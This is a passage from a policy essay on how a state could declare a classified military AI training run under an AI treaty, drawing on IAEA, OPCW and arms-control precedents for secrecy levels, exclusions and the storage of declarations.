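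The leak is also a reason to let fewer offices handle the declaration. The American draft passed through three collecting agencies, the State Department, the National Security Council, the White House clerks, several offices of the House of Representatives and a printer. State A could involve only the ministry, the national authority and one approving official. A parliament that wants oversight could examine the rules for clearing declarations or have a small committee of its members see the declarations themselves.

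### Why the exclusion would not suit a moratorium

The IAEA loses very little by excluding American military sites. The United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations remarked, inspectors have little to discover there. The American declaration serves mainly as an example to other countries. The committee added that Washington would declare only unclassified activities, and only those it could open enough for the IAEA to verify. But if State A applied that rule to its own run, the ministry would have nothing to declare, and nobody would check a run that the treaty does limit.

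Other nuclear powers also wrote exceptions for themselves. Uribe and colleagues found that Russia's protocol allows an exception wherever security or "the national interest" is at risk, and that Russia and China both dropped the articles that would have let inspectors in. Britain and France limited most of their reporting to work done for or with countries without nuclear weapons. All five would probably ask for something similar in an AI treaty, and State B would be right to worry about what the others were hiding.

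The American defaults are also wrong for a moratorium. When information is missing or time runs out, officials exclude the item from the declaration. That is tolerable for a reactor, which exists whether or not anyone declares it. But the ministry can postpone a training run, so a moratorium can use the opposite default and bar the run until the review is complete. Delay then hurts the ministry, which is best placed to hurry the reviewers. If State A withdraws a declaration after the run has begun, it should also have to stop the chips.

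Declaring a 17-day training run would still take 120 days of waiting, 60 for the military review and 60 for the legislature. State A could save most of that time by clearing the form in advance. Reviewers would decide once which fields the ministry may fill in, how precisely, and for which sites. For each new run, an official would only check that the entries stay within those limits and together reveal nothing classified. An unusual run, such as one using an ally's data, would still need a full review.

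### Chemical declarations

The United States clears its chemical declarations through a similar chain. The State Department is the national authority, Commerce collects reports from companies, and the Defense Department prepares the reports on its own weapons and their destruction.

But the treaty behind them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no national security exclusion for declarations. It allows a state to make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and other protective equipment, but the state must declare the laboratory, accept inspections and hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total. The draft AI agreement sets similar terms for State A, which may train a model for defence if it stays under a limit and reports the run.

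States may create their own exclusions even if the treaty has none. When the US Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it gave the president power to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty should therefore specify what happens when a national reviewer refuses to clear a run for declaration. For example, the run could lose its approval.

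### Reporting a submarine without describing it

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is an established rule for reporting a military activity while keeping its details secret. States without nuclear weapons have promised not to build any, but they may use nuclear material for other military purposes, mainly to power submarines. Paragraph 14 lets them take the material out of ordinary IAEA checks while they do so.

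The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make the material into a weapon. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which the checks will be suspended. During the suspension, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition and of any exports. The checks resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

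The IAEA's consent covers only timing and procedure, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency learns how much uranium has gone to the navy, what kind it is and roughly when to expect it back, but not how the reactor works. It also has no veto over the submarine. The draft AI agreement, by contrast, requires inspectors to approve State A's run in writing.

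State A could announce, for example, that 512 registered chips were leaving normal monitoring for a military training run and would return by a stated date. It would disclose nothing about the code, the data or the purpose.

The return date would do more work than it does for a submarine. Even at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the 512 chips would need almost 23 days to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors see the chips return within 22 days and know that no others took part, they can be sure that the run stayed below the ban, however clever the ministry's engineers are. (If the chips used 8-bit arithmetic, the safe period would be 11 days, which is too short for State A's plan.)

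The ministry would still have the model after the chips came back, and the model is what State B fears. The time limit is also useless for enforcing the lower cap on post-training, because the same chips could pass 10^23 FLOP in under two and a half days.

### Australia and Brazil test the rule

No state had completed a paragraph 14 arrangement when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones. Five years after the announcement, Australia had still not agreed an arrangement with the IAEA. On 10 September 2026, Britain promised the IAEA's Board of Governors, on behalf of the AUKUS partners, that the Board would receive the text once Australia and the agency's staff had settled it (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK Right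 of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

Their talks in 2026 covered practical matters such as how to draw the accounting zone and how to treat the new shipyards and other sites. Inspectors have visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Australia also has an incentive to finish, because the mission has said that Britain and the United States may transfer the nuclear material and equipment only after the arrangement is in place.

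Brazil is building its own nuclear submarine. The IAEA (2024) reported that in December 2021 Brazil asked to discuss special procedures for the fuel. It made the request under a similar article in an agreement that also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency. By November 2025 the technical talks had accelerated and the IAEA was regularly checking design information, according to *IAEA11月理事会* (2025) by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.

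China has repeatedly put the Australian plan on the Board's agenda. The AUKUS governments call this a political campaign and deny that Australia is breaking its obligations or that anyone intends to bypass the Board. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Noah Mayhew wrote that the opponents' main request is for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement for every state in Australia's position. The AUKUS governments answer that each state has a right to negotiate with the IAEA directly and in confidence.

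Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, objects to the exemption itself, arguing that taking naval fuel out of full checks creates two tiers of states under rules that are supposed to be universal. The European Union's milder *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) noted Australia's pledge not to enrich uranium or produce nuclear fuel, and asked for full consideration of any proliferation risks.

Rauf's objection would be stronger for AI. Few countries can plausibly claim to need a nuclear submarine, but any government with a computing cluster can call a training run military, and states would often do so if that label brought lighter checks.

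A model arrangement also looks sensible for AI, whatever China's motives for pressing the issue. Australia can negotiate for years because submarines take decades to plan and build, but State A needs an answer within weeks. The parties should therefore write the standard terms into the treaty before any of them has a particular run to protect.

### The biological weapons protocol

Secrecy about defence work can also help prevent a verification system from being created. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but set up no inspectorate. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, and to accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

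American officials argued that the protocol would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information without catching a determined cheat. Biodefence work is awkward to declare because a laboratory that studies how an attacker might use a germ does some of the same work as the attacker. An accurate description can look like evidence of a violation, and it shows an enemy which attacks the country fears or can't yet stop. A ministry that trains a model to find weaknesses in its own networks would have the same difficulty.

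But confidentiality was only part of the problem. Daley lists export controls among the disputes, alongside biodefence and commercial secrets. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western restrictions on trade in biotechnology, but Western governments were determined to keep them. Better secrecy rules might not have saved the protocol, because the United States also doubted that the visits would find much. Governments will accept some risk to their secrets if they expect to learn something worthwhile about their rivals, and in 2001 the United States, the most powerful party, did not expect to.

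### Three declarations State A could send

Suppose State A's reviewers are choosing between three versions of a declaration. The first is complete and gives the treaty body access to the code, data and checkpoints. The second is the one-page declaration with a list of what the ministry has left out. The third is only a notice that a military run in the reporting band will take place at a registered site.

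| Version | What the treaty body can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full declaration | The declared run began from scratch, stayed under the cap and used approved methods | That State A did no other run elsewhere |
| Named omissions | The run stayed under 10^24 FLOP, if inspectors confirm the chips, the dates and the number format | That it began from scratch or used only approved methods, unless inspectors can check this on site |
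| Bare notice | State A has admitted that a run will take place | Anything about its size, starting point or methods |

Only the full declaration would settle every question about this run, and State A's reviewers would almost certainly refuse to clear it. Even the full declaration could not rule out other runs, because the ministry could open a harmless run to inspectors and do the sensitive one on chips it never registered. Intelligence services and the people who track chip sales would have to find those chips.

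A bare notice is useful even though it contains little information. Once every military run requires a notice, a run without one is a violation whatever its size, and State B needs to prove only that the run happened. Without that rule, State B would also have to prove that the run was large enough to count. State A could, however, make the notices uninformative by filing one every month, whether or not it plans to train anything. Each notice should therefore specify a number of chips and expire on a fixed date, as a paragraph 14 arrangement does where possible.

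How much State A may leave out should depend on the size of the run. Below 10^23 FLOP, the starting point makes no difference to the caps, so a notice with a short time limit could be enough to prove compliance with them. The limit would be two days for 512 chips using 16-bit arithmetic. Compliance with the approved list of methods would still need a separate check. State A's run is too large for a notice to be enough.

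That leaves named omissions as the realistic choice for State A, provided inspectors can check the starting point at the ministry. The list should separate what State A leaves out of the written declaration but will show on site from what it will not show anyone. The treaty body could then give a qualified finding, as a financial auditor does when some of the books are missing. It might report that it had verified the size, and that State A had declared a start from scratch but had not let anyone test the claim. State B would then know what it was taking on trust. If a defector later produced an old model that the ministry had started from, State A would be shown to have signed a false statement, which is harder to explain away than an omission.

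### When a private laboratory does the training

All of this assumes that the ministry knows what it is declaring. If it hires a private laboratory, neither could fill in the form alone. The ministry knows the purpose and where the data came from, while the laboratory knows the code, the techniques and the model that training started from.

American nuclear rules deal with this through defence contracts. A standard clause in contracts for research and development and for major weapons programmes requires contractors to tell the Defense Department if the Additional Protocol obliges them to report any of their activities, according to the text reproduced by OMB.report. The official in charge of the programme must then work out whether and how the IAEA could have access, or justify the national security exclusion in writing. Uribe and colleagues note that the exclusion can cover sites that contractors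 own and run.

State A should copy the duty to tell the ministry first. If the laboratory reported the classified run directly to the national authority along with its commercial runs, many more officials would learn that it worked for the ministry. The draft AI agreement binds both the laboratory and the ministry, so the contract also needs to say which of them makes the declaration. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has done it.

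A contracted laboratory could do the most unintended damage when it chooses which parameters a run starts from. If it has a good commercial model, it would naturally build on that model to save time and money. The ministry might then declare in good faith a new model trained from scratch, when it had in fact paid for a banned run. Before anyone signs the declaration, the laboratory should give the ministry a written statement of which parameters the run started from, with records that inspectors can examine.

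The laboratory will have its own objections, since it may want to hide its techniques from competitors and even from its client. Its lawyers should be able to ask for trade secret protection during the review, but not to remove a field that the treaty requires.

If the 512 chips sit in a commercial data centre with 20,000 others, an exclusion based on nearness to military work, like the American one, could shield the whole building, with about 40 times as much computing as the ministry uses. The treaty should let State A protect only the chips assigned to the classified run. Even then, if the laboratory's commercial reports leave out 512 chips for 17 days and account for all the others, a reader can work out the run's size and dates from the gap. The reviewers will therefore have to clear those reports as well as the ministry's.

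## Marking the declaration with a secrecy level

Once State A's government has agreed on the text of its declaration, an official has to mark it with a secrecy level so that people who handle it abroad know how carefully to treat it. State A can't rely on its own marks for this, because they have no legal force in an international organisation or in State B. Treaty marks can likewise lack legal force inside State A, as the IAEA's label did in the United States before the leak of 2009.

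The OPCW therefore has its own three levels and tells its members how to treat information at each level. Its Policy on Confidentiality, last revised in 2017, sets a test for each level based on the harm a leak could do to a state, a company, a citizen or the treaty itself (OPCW, 2017).

| Level | Harm test | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Disclosure would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
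| OPCW PROTECTED | Disclosure may cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection plans, inspection reports |
| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Disclosure would cause serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy | Chemical samples and their analysis, site plans and photographs, process settings, customer lists |

Whoever chooses the level must also consider whether a leak would give someone a selective advantage. This matters for training techniques because a rival could copy them without visibly harming State A.

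The middle level is defined by what a leak may do and the top level by what it would do, so information whose leak might cause serious damage, but probably wouldn't, has no obvious place. Much of State A's declaration is like that, since a size band or a start date is dangerous mainly when State B can combine it with other information.

The policy's examples don't determine a declaration's level either, since declarations appear in the lists for all three levels. The state that submits a declaration chooses its level. It may also choose none, but that doesn't make the information public. In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, the OPCW (2008) told governments that its staff strictly control even unclassified submissions and need the state's consent to release them.

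### Who chooses the mark

A state makes the final decision on the secrecy level of anything it supplies. If it sends unmarked material that looks confidential, the Director-General applies a provisional level and promptly asks the state to confirm, change or remove it. When OPCW staff write a document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General decides. The author must take account of the levels of the source material, so an assessment of a HIGHLY PROTECTED declaration will probably start out HIGHLY PROTECTED too.

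The rules are stricter during inspections, when people may show or say things that haven't been marked yet. Inspectors must treat any unmarked sensitive information as HIGHLY PROTECTED until the host state tells them otherwise. The host can set a level on the spot, with immediate effect, or beforehand in the agreement that governs inspections at the site. If an inspector at State A's ministry glimpsed the name of an unrelated project on a whiteboard, they could not write it down and would have to treat what they remembered as HIGHLY PROTECTED.

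Only the state that supplied the information can change its mark, even where the OPCW's staff have repeated the information in their own report. Other states that have received the information, and senior OPCW staff, can request a change if they have a clear operational need. If the supplying state wants a change, the Director-General may discuss the consequences with it but must carry out the request.

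Secrecy markings last indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. The Director-General may ask a state to declassify old records but needs its written consent, so the records stay secret if the state never replies. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's confidentiality annex, in which the OPCW's members asked for clear criteria to ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy.

### Marks, readers and violations

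In the OPCW's system, the secrecy level determines only how people must protect the information. Who receives it depends on their need to know and on what the treaty entitles member states to see. State A could mark every line of its declaration HIGHLY PROTECTED, and State B would still be on the list of recipients. Officials used to national secrets might expect a high level to mean few readers, so an AI declaration should list the level and the permitted readers on separate lines.

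The OPCW policy also forbids states from using a confidentiality mark to hide a violation. But it gives the Director-General no power to remove a misused mark, and nobody can show that a mark hides a violation without knowing what the mark covers.

Much of the enforcement comes from setting the secrecy level of information separately from who may read it. If inspectors need to see the parameters from which State A's run started, the ministry cannot cite a HIGHLY PROTECTED mark as grounds to refuse. To hide the parameters, it would have to deny the inspectors access, which they can report.

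Inspectors must also be able to report what they find. Suppose the file shows that State A started from a downloaded model, which would make its run illegal. The file would keep the secrecy level State A gave it, but the treaty body produced the finding, so under OPCW rules the Director-General would set the finding's level. The OPCW annex allows staff to put the contents of an inspection report into a less sensitive form before sending it outside the organisation and the inspected state. Staff could therefore tell other governments that the run did not start from scratch, without revealing any parameters.

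Making that sentence public would be harder. If the finding is confidential partly because of what it reveals about State A, the Director-General needs State A's written consent to declassify it. An AI treaty should not give a state accused of cheating that veto. It could require every state to consent in advance to the release of any finding of compliance or violation, without the evidence, which would keep its original secrecy level.

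If State A denies access, the treaty body doesn't have to prove a motive. The annex lets states protect their secrets only if they still demonstrate compliance, so inspectors can report that State A hasn't demonstrated it. Under an AI treaty, the run should then lose its approval. A further penalty would be difficult to impose under Scher and colleagues' draft, because a member of the Executive Council could block action against itself.

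Inspectors should also be able to challenge a mark directly. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification banned officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. It also directed people with authorised access to challenge marks they believed were wrong and required agencies to protect them from retribution. An AI treaty could offer inspectors the same protection and send disputes to a small panel whose members work for neither the treaty body nor the state concerned. The panel would have to read the disputed material at the ministry, so a few more people would see it, but without the panel State A would be the only judge of its own marks.

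### What the IAEA reveals about its levels

The IAEA also has secrecy levels, but its published accounts explain them much less fully. Its Board of Governors approved a regime for protecting confidential safeguards information in 1997. The definition in the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), says the regime protects all the confidential information the agency acquires and links it to the Additional Protocol, but names no levels. IAEA (2014), a longer account of the agency's information security, mentions extra protection for rooms containing "highly confidential" information but doesn't explain what harm would justify the term. The label on the leaked American draft, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", presumably belongs to the same system.

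The IAEA's basic secrecy rule doesn't depend on levels, so it restricts a minor detail of a plant's layout as tightly as a trade secret. Under the 1968 safeguards rules, which IAEA (2026) reprints, staff may disclose confidential facts only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised because their safeguards duties require it.

Secrecy levels still matter to the IAEA's daily work, and staff have to learn to use them. According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016), the agency improved its procedures for classifying information in 2015 and taught a new course on the subject to 700 people in 16 sessions.

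That report is itself an example of marking different parts of a document differently. Its cover restricts distribution and limits the report to official use, but it also invites the Board to authorise the release of two parts, the agency's conclusions and the background to them. Its data on individual states were not among the parts proposed for release. (The full report has nevertheless ended up on the website Arms Control Law.)

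The OPCW's system is the better model for an AI treaty because its tests for assigning secrecy levels are public. State A's reviewers could read them before deciding what to declare and know what protection to expect. The IAEA's need-to-know rule is a useful supplement, since even information marked at a low secrecy level shouldn't circulate among staff who don't need it.

### Finding a national equivalent

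The OPCW's members must protect the information they receive at least as well as they protect their own comparable secrets. The policy has no table matching OPCW secrecy levels to national ones, so each government decides what is comparable, though it must explain its handling arrangements on request. State B could decide that RESTRICTED corresponds to the mark it uses for routine documents such as staff telephone lists, and State A might not find out unless someone asked.

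Matching the damage each level refers to gives a rough conversion between OPCW and American levels. HIGHLY PROTECTED and Secret both refer to serious damage. PROTECTED, which refers to substantial damage, is closest to Confidential, and RESTRICTED has no clear American counterpart. The OPCW has no counterpart to Top Secret, which refers to exceptionally grave damage. If the United States submitted a Top Secret document, the document would be marked HIGHLY PROTECTED, the same level as a chemical company's customer list, and other governments could reasonably treat it as merely Secret.

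NATO has four secrecy levels for such documents, the highest being COSMIC TOP SECRET, according to Fandom's *Classified information*. But NATO's members share secrets because they expect to fight on the same side, while the OPCW's members include states that might fight each other.

The OPCW deals with the most sensitive material mainly by not collecting it. Inspectors usually read process diagrams and similar papers at the site and leave them there. Those papers need no OPCW mark, whatever their national secrecy level, but inspectors must treat what they learn from them as HIGHLY PROTECTED.

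The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires the companies it regulates to show authorised IAEA representatives classified national security information relevant to a visit, once the commission has approved the disclosure in writing. State A could likewise show inspectors a Top Secret file on site without first assigning it a treaty secrecy level.

An AI treaty should settle in advance which national secrecy levels match the treaty's levels for written declarations. Each state would submit a table listing the national level it will apply to each treaty level and the law that punishes disclosure. Other states could then check that table before sending anything. A state could still fail to do what its table promises, but the table would at least prevent the confusion that led to the American leak.

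State A's reviewers should also ask whether every detail of the run needs to be Top Secret. A ministry may give a whole project that level because of its most sensitive part, probably the training data. The number format does not become Top Secret just because it is filed with that part.

### Marking State A's page

The OPCW's policy refers to the classification of an "item of information", which can be smaller than a document, so a state could give each field its own mark. For State A's one-page declaration, they might look like this:

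| Field | OPCW level | Reason | When State A could lower or remove the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the chip register entry | RESTRICTED | Reveals little to anyone who cannot open the register | When the cluster closes |
| Start and end dates | HIGHLY PROTECTED | Could expose the timing of a military operation | To PROTECTED when the operation is over |
| Number format | RESTRICTED | Narrows an outsider's estimate of the run's size | After two years |
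| Size band | PROTECTED | Shows the scale of the effort | After three years |
| Starting point | RESTRICTED | Shows only that the ministry builds its own models | After two years |
| Techniques | PROTECTED | The combination suggests the direction of research | When others have published similar work, or after two years |
| List of omissions | HIGHLY PROTECTED | Could reveal an ally's help or an intelligence source | No fixed date; review every five years |

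These levels are judgements, and a cautious ministry would set several of them higher. The register entry would need to be marked at least PROTECTED, because it reveals the site's location.

Two of the declaration's fields, the dates and the omissions, are HIGHLY PROTECTED, so the whole page has to be as well. State A could move those two fields to a separate sheet and mark the rest PROTECTED. The PROTECTED sheet would be enough for staff who study whether the treaty's thresholds are still set at the right level. Inspectors who check the run would need both sheets.

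A declaration's title can also leak information. According to the OPCW supplement, when a document with a confidential title is ready for collection, OPCW staff tell the delegation only that "a document" is available. State A's title shouldn't mention the ministry or the purpose of the run. It also shouldn't include a serial number, because a declaration numbered 14 would reveal that there were 13 earlier ones.

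The code, data, checkpoints and detailed test results would have no OPCW level while they stayed at the ministry. State A should still list them in the site agreement and say how inspectors must treat their notes. Otherwise, every notebook page would start as HIGHLY PROTECTED, even if it recorded only routine details such as the inspectors' arrival time.

### Marking too high or too low

State A's officials could avoid all this work by marking everything HIGHLY PROTECTED. Under the OPCW's rules, nobody could overrule them, and an official is much more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for choosing too high a level.

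Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of American government secrecy, sorted classified information into genuine, political and bureaucratic secrets, according to a draft literature review by InterPARES Trust (2017), a research project on digital records. Disclosing a genuine secret could damage national security in some identifiable way, and Aftergood considered the other two categories an abuse. State A's run certainly contains genuine secrets, but if a ministry marks the number format HIGHLY PROTECTED out of habit, it creates a bureaucratic secret.

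Overusing the highest secrecy level creates work for the officials who control access. The OPCW must authorise access to HIGHLY PROTECTED information in writing, case by case. In 2014, the IAEA was receiving about 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations a year. If an AI treaty body followed the OPCW's rule and received as many declarations, all with the highest mark and five readers each, it would have to write 10,500 authorisations a year, or about 42 every working day. Overworked officials would soon approve requests without checking them, and the highest mark would then protect very little.

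High marks also spread to the treaty body's own documents, because anyone who writes one must consider the levels of its sources. A routine summary that draws on ten over-marked declarations could end up HIGHLY PROTECTED too. And if every field has the highest mark, a new analyst can't tell from the marks that the list of omissions could expose an ally while the number format is almost harmless.

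Marking a declaration too low is probably less common than marking it too high, but the damage is harder to undo. State A can raise the mark at any time, but people who have already read the declaration will still know what it says.

State A has good reason to mark the dates and omissions in any single declaration too high rather than too low. Over-marking is a bigger problem for a treaty body that handles hundreds of declarations, because it slows every check and may delay the approval of lawful runs. The body can't expect State A to give up protection for the sake of the system, so the treaty should make high marks slightly inconvenient for the states that use them.

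One way is to ask for reasons. When an American nuclear company asks that a document not be physically sent to the IAEA, the NRC requires it to identify the document, or the relevant part, and to state its reasons in full. The commission then weighs the company's concerns against the United States' duty to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI treaty could require a one-sentence reason for each field given the highest mark. "Reveals the timing of a military operation" would justify that mark for State A's dates, but the ministry would struggle to justify it for the number format. The treaty body could also publish how many fields each state had marked at each level, which would embarrass a government that used only the highest.

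### What an AI treaty should change

The scheme has no equivalent of Top Secret, but adding one as a fourth level wouldn't persuade State A to send its training data abroad. It would also help spies find the most sensitive files, and governments that now overuse HIGHLY PROTECTED would start to overuse the new level. Four-level schemes are common, though. NATO has four levels, and the international standard ISO 27002, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, suggests that organisations could base a scheme on four.

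The fourth level would be better defined as material that never leaves the state that owns it. Inspectors could examine it on site and report only an agreed result, such as that the run started from random numbers. The OPCW already works much like this, but mostly through exceptions and site agreements. A named level would make the protection automatic. It would also commit State A to showing inspectors the material, since a file could have this mark only if they were allowed to see it.

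The treaty should also let the Director-General raise a mark without the state's consent. The OPCW's rule against changing a state's mark protects the state from careless officials. The rule makes sense when the state would suffer most from a leak. But whoever steals a copy of a trained model can use it against anyone, so if a state gave a checkpoint a low mark, everyone else would share the risk. Lowering a mark should still require the state's agreement.

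Expiry needs the most thought, because a single date for the whole declaration would be too early for some fields and too late for others. The American order of 2009 on classification told officials to choose a date or event after which the information would no longer be sensitive. If they couldn't, the usual limit was ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Ten years is sensible for a military site plan but far too long for most training techniques, which other developers may discover and publish within a year or two. The identity of an ally who supplied intelligence data may need protection for decades.

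The mark on each field should last for a default period, perhaps two years for techniques and five for cluster size. The treaty body would warn State A 60 days before a mark expired, and State A could extend it by giving a reason. If State A didn't reply, the mark would drop by one level. Under OPCW rules, by contrast, a mark stays in place indefinitely if the state says nothing. Lowering the mark wouldn't make anything public, because release would still require State A's consent.

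The warning would also give State A time to check which marks expire together. If the marks on the dates and the chip count expired in the same month, many more people could calculate the size of the run, even if the size band kept its mark for another year.

Test results are the hardest part of the declaration to give a date for ending secrecy. A model's weaknesses can survive in later models built from it, so a flaw reported five years ago might still exist in a system the ministry uses. For those results, the countdown should begin only when the ministry retires the last model descended from this run.

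## Choosing where the sensitive material is kept

Marking a file secret does not prevent its theft, so State A also has to decide where to keep each part. The written declaration is only a page, and one person could carry it and all the material behind it out of a building. A trillion tokens of training text take up about four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The final parameters of a 50-billion-parameter model take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A hundred checkpoints of that model, each with the extra numbers needed to resume training, would take up about 70 terabytes, which fits on a small box of disks.

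State A could send this material to the treaty body, keep it at the ministry, or seal it so that nobody acting alone can read or alter it. It can also keep a document and submit a cryptographic commitment, a short code that hides the document's content but makes any later change to it detectable.

### On the treaty body's computers

Until 2014, governments were authorised to send classified documents to the OPCW only by hand delivery. Most sent them by diplomatic pouch to their delegates in The Hague, who carried them to the organisation's staff. The OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) attributes late declarations to this routine and notes that confidential papers sometimes arrived by ordinary post or plain email instead. The SIX system opened in July 2014 and lets governments upload encrypted files.

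Each user of SIX, the system through which states upload declarations to the OPCW, has a public key and a private key. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An official in State A would sign the declaration with their own private key to prove who sent it, then encrypt it with the OPCW's public key and upload it. SIX automatically confirms the upload and the download, and OPCW staff write back to confirm that they have decrypted the file. An AI treaty would need similar receipts, because State A must be able to prove that it declared the run before starting it.

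SIX can carry files at every secrecy level in both directions, and each government may name up to four users (OPCW, *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System*, 2025). Using it remains optional. By April 2026, 69 of the 193 members had registered, and 42 of the 72 declarations on the previous year's activities had come through SIX (OPCW, *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System*, 2026).

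The encryption hides a file's contents, but an eavesdropper may still notice that State A has sent one. SIX sends its alerts by unencrypted email, and the OPCW warns users to keep classified information out of them. If a spy saw an alert on 20 February, State B could guess that a run would start soon. State A could prevent this by uploading a file of the same size every month, leaving it blank unless it had a run to declare.

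Another weakness is that a single private key at the OPCW decrypts what governments send, so anyone who stole it could read every upload they had copied. SIX also contains software from outside companies, which the OPCW does not fully control, and its terms exclude liability for losses from using the system. State A's ministry would have to accept these risks or go back to using the pouch.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy governs how staff store a file once it arrives. They must control access to the classified network's servers, supervise and record repairs, and log each person who opens a confidential file, with the date and time. Nobody may log on under a colleague's name. An employee normally needs the recorded consent of an authorised senior colleague to copy a HIGHLY PROTECTED file, and must number every copy. Files about a particular facility carry a code in place of the facility's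 name, as far as effective verification allows, so that a reader cannot immediately tell which site they describe.

That code would protect State A only if nothing else in the file identified the site. The chip count could identify it, because few governments will own a military cluster of exactly 512 chips. The treaty body should therefore keep the chip register and the declarations on separate systems with different administrators, so that a thief who broke into one system would get either the dates or the chip records, but not both.

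Access logs are useful only if somebody checks them. The OPCW gives this job to its internal oversight office, which is separate from the staff who run the secrecy system. The OPCW (2025) reported that the office missed two planned IT audits in 2024 because its auditor's term had ended and the office was reorganising. The organisation also recorded 23 breaches of confidentiality that year and 26 the year before, against targets of no more than 14 and 15. About one a year fell into the most serious class. Governments cause some of the problems by delivering confidential information insecurely, though the OPCW says this happened less often after it trained national officials.

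The IAEA keeps its servers in a highly secure data centre and has a second centre ready to take over if the first fails. In 2015 it finished moving its safeguards data off an old mainframe, improved its encryption, and had its own staff and outsiders look for vulnerabilities.

The IAEA collects much of its data remotely. At the end of 2015 it was receiving 820 data streams from instruments at 136 facilities. Of these, 456 came from electronic seals, 255 from cameras, and 109 from radiation detectors and similar monitors. Remote collection saves inspectors' time and lets the agency see quickly when an instrument is starting to fail.

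State A would not want a live stream from its cluster's power meter. Encryption could keep the readings from an eavesdropper, but the treaty body's staff would still see the run start and stop in real time. The meter could instead store its readings under seal for inspectors to collect later. State A might well allow live reports from a seal on a locked cabinet, since they would reveal little more than whether anyone had opened it.

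Central storage lets the treaty body's staff consult a file at any hour without asking State A, compare one run with earlier ones, and keep their records if relations with State A collapse. But a single break-in could expose every member's secrets.

### What intruders have reached

Hackers have stolen data from the IAEA. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 scientists associated with the agency and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. The data came from an old server that the IAEA had already shut down, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). A spokeswoman said the agency's experts had been working on a possible vulnerability in that server before the theft, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). Nobody had wiped the server, according to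 Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on a specialist blog.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, was confident that the hackers had not taken safeguards information, the material that inspectors use. But he said the agency did not know everything about the incident, which had happened several months earlier, as The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information* reported. The group then published more data and claimed that it could reach highly sensitive information, on which the IAEA declined to comment, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*. So the hackers certainly stole contact details, but the public has only the agency's assurance about everything else. After a similar break-in, the treaty body might not be able to tell State A what had been taken.

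The treaty body should therefore delete old copies. The OPCW's policy calls for a register of destroyed material and for witnesses to its destruction. An AI treaty should also set a deadline for deletion and require the body to send State A a certificate each time. The certificate should cover backups and retired machines as well as the live system.

The best-known cyber operation against the OPCW involved one of its own members. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, disrupted an operation by a Russian military intelligence team, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Dutch caught four alleged agents near the OPCW's headquarters with specialist hacking equipment, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018). The OPCW (2018) said it had noticed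 more hostile activity since the start of that year, had told its members and had taken measures in response. Its statement did not describe those measures or mention any stolen files.

The host country's intelligence service, not the OPCW's own security staff, got the credit for stopping this operation. An AI treaty body would probably depend on its host in the same way. State A and State B would therefore both have to trust the host country, since a service that can guard the body's networks may also be able to read the data on them.

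Neither case shows an intruder reaching the most closely guarded declarations. But an AI treaty body that stored model checkpoints would be a more tempting target, because a thief could run a stolen model the same day, whereas a thief with the plan of a chemical plant still has to build it. Checkpoints should never go to headquarters, however good its security is.

### In a locked room at the ministry

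Sensitive papers that OPCW inspectors read on site can stay locked up at the inspected facility. Under the OPCW's policy, the facility should match the organisation's own minimum storage standards as far as practicable.

The policy also covers equipment that has picked up secrets unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors and their hosts can detach the part holding the information and leave it at the site, or send the equipment to headquarters under a joint seal for cleaning. If nothing else works, the whole device stays behind. At State A's ministry, inspectors could read the code on a laptop whose drive never leaves the building. The draft AI agreement's ban on removing any storage device is stricter, but it seems justified when an entire training set fits on one disk.

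On-site storage protects State A from the treaty body's mistakes, because hackers who break into the body's headquarters won't find the material there. It also means State A doesn't have to send an ally's data abroad, which the ally might forbid.

The treaty body bears the risk instead. State A could edit the records before inspectors arrive, or delay the visit until the 17-day run was over. A fire or a coup could destroy the only copy. Inspectors would also need State A's permission again if they wanted to re-examine the records years later, perhaps because someone had invented a better test for whether a model was developed from an older one.

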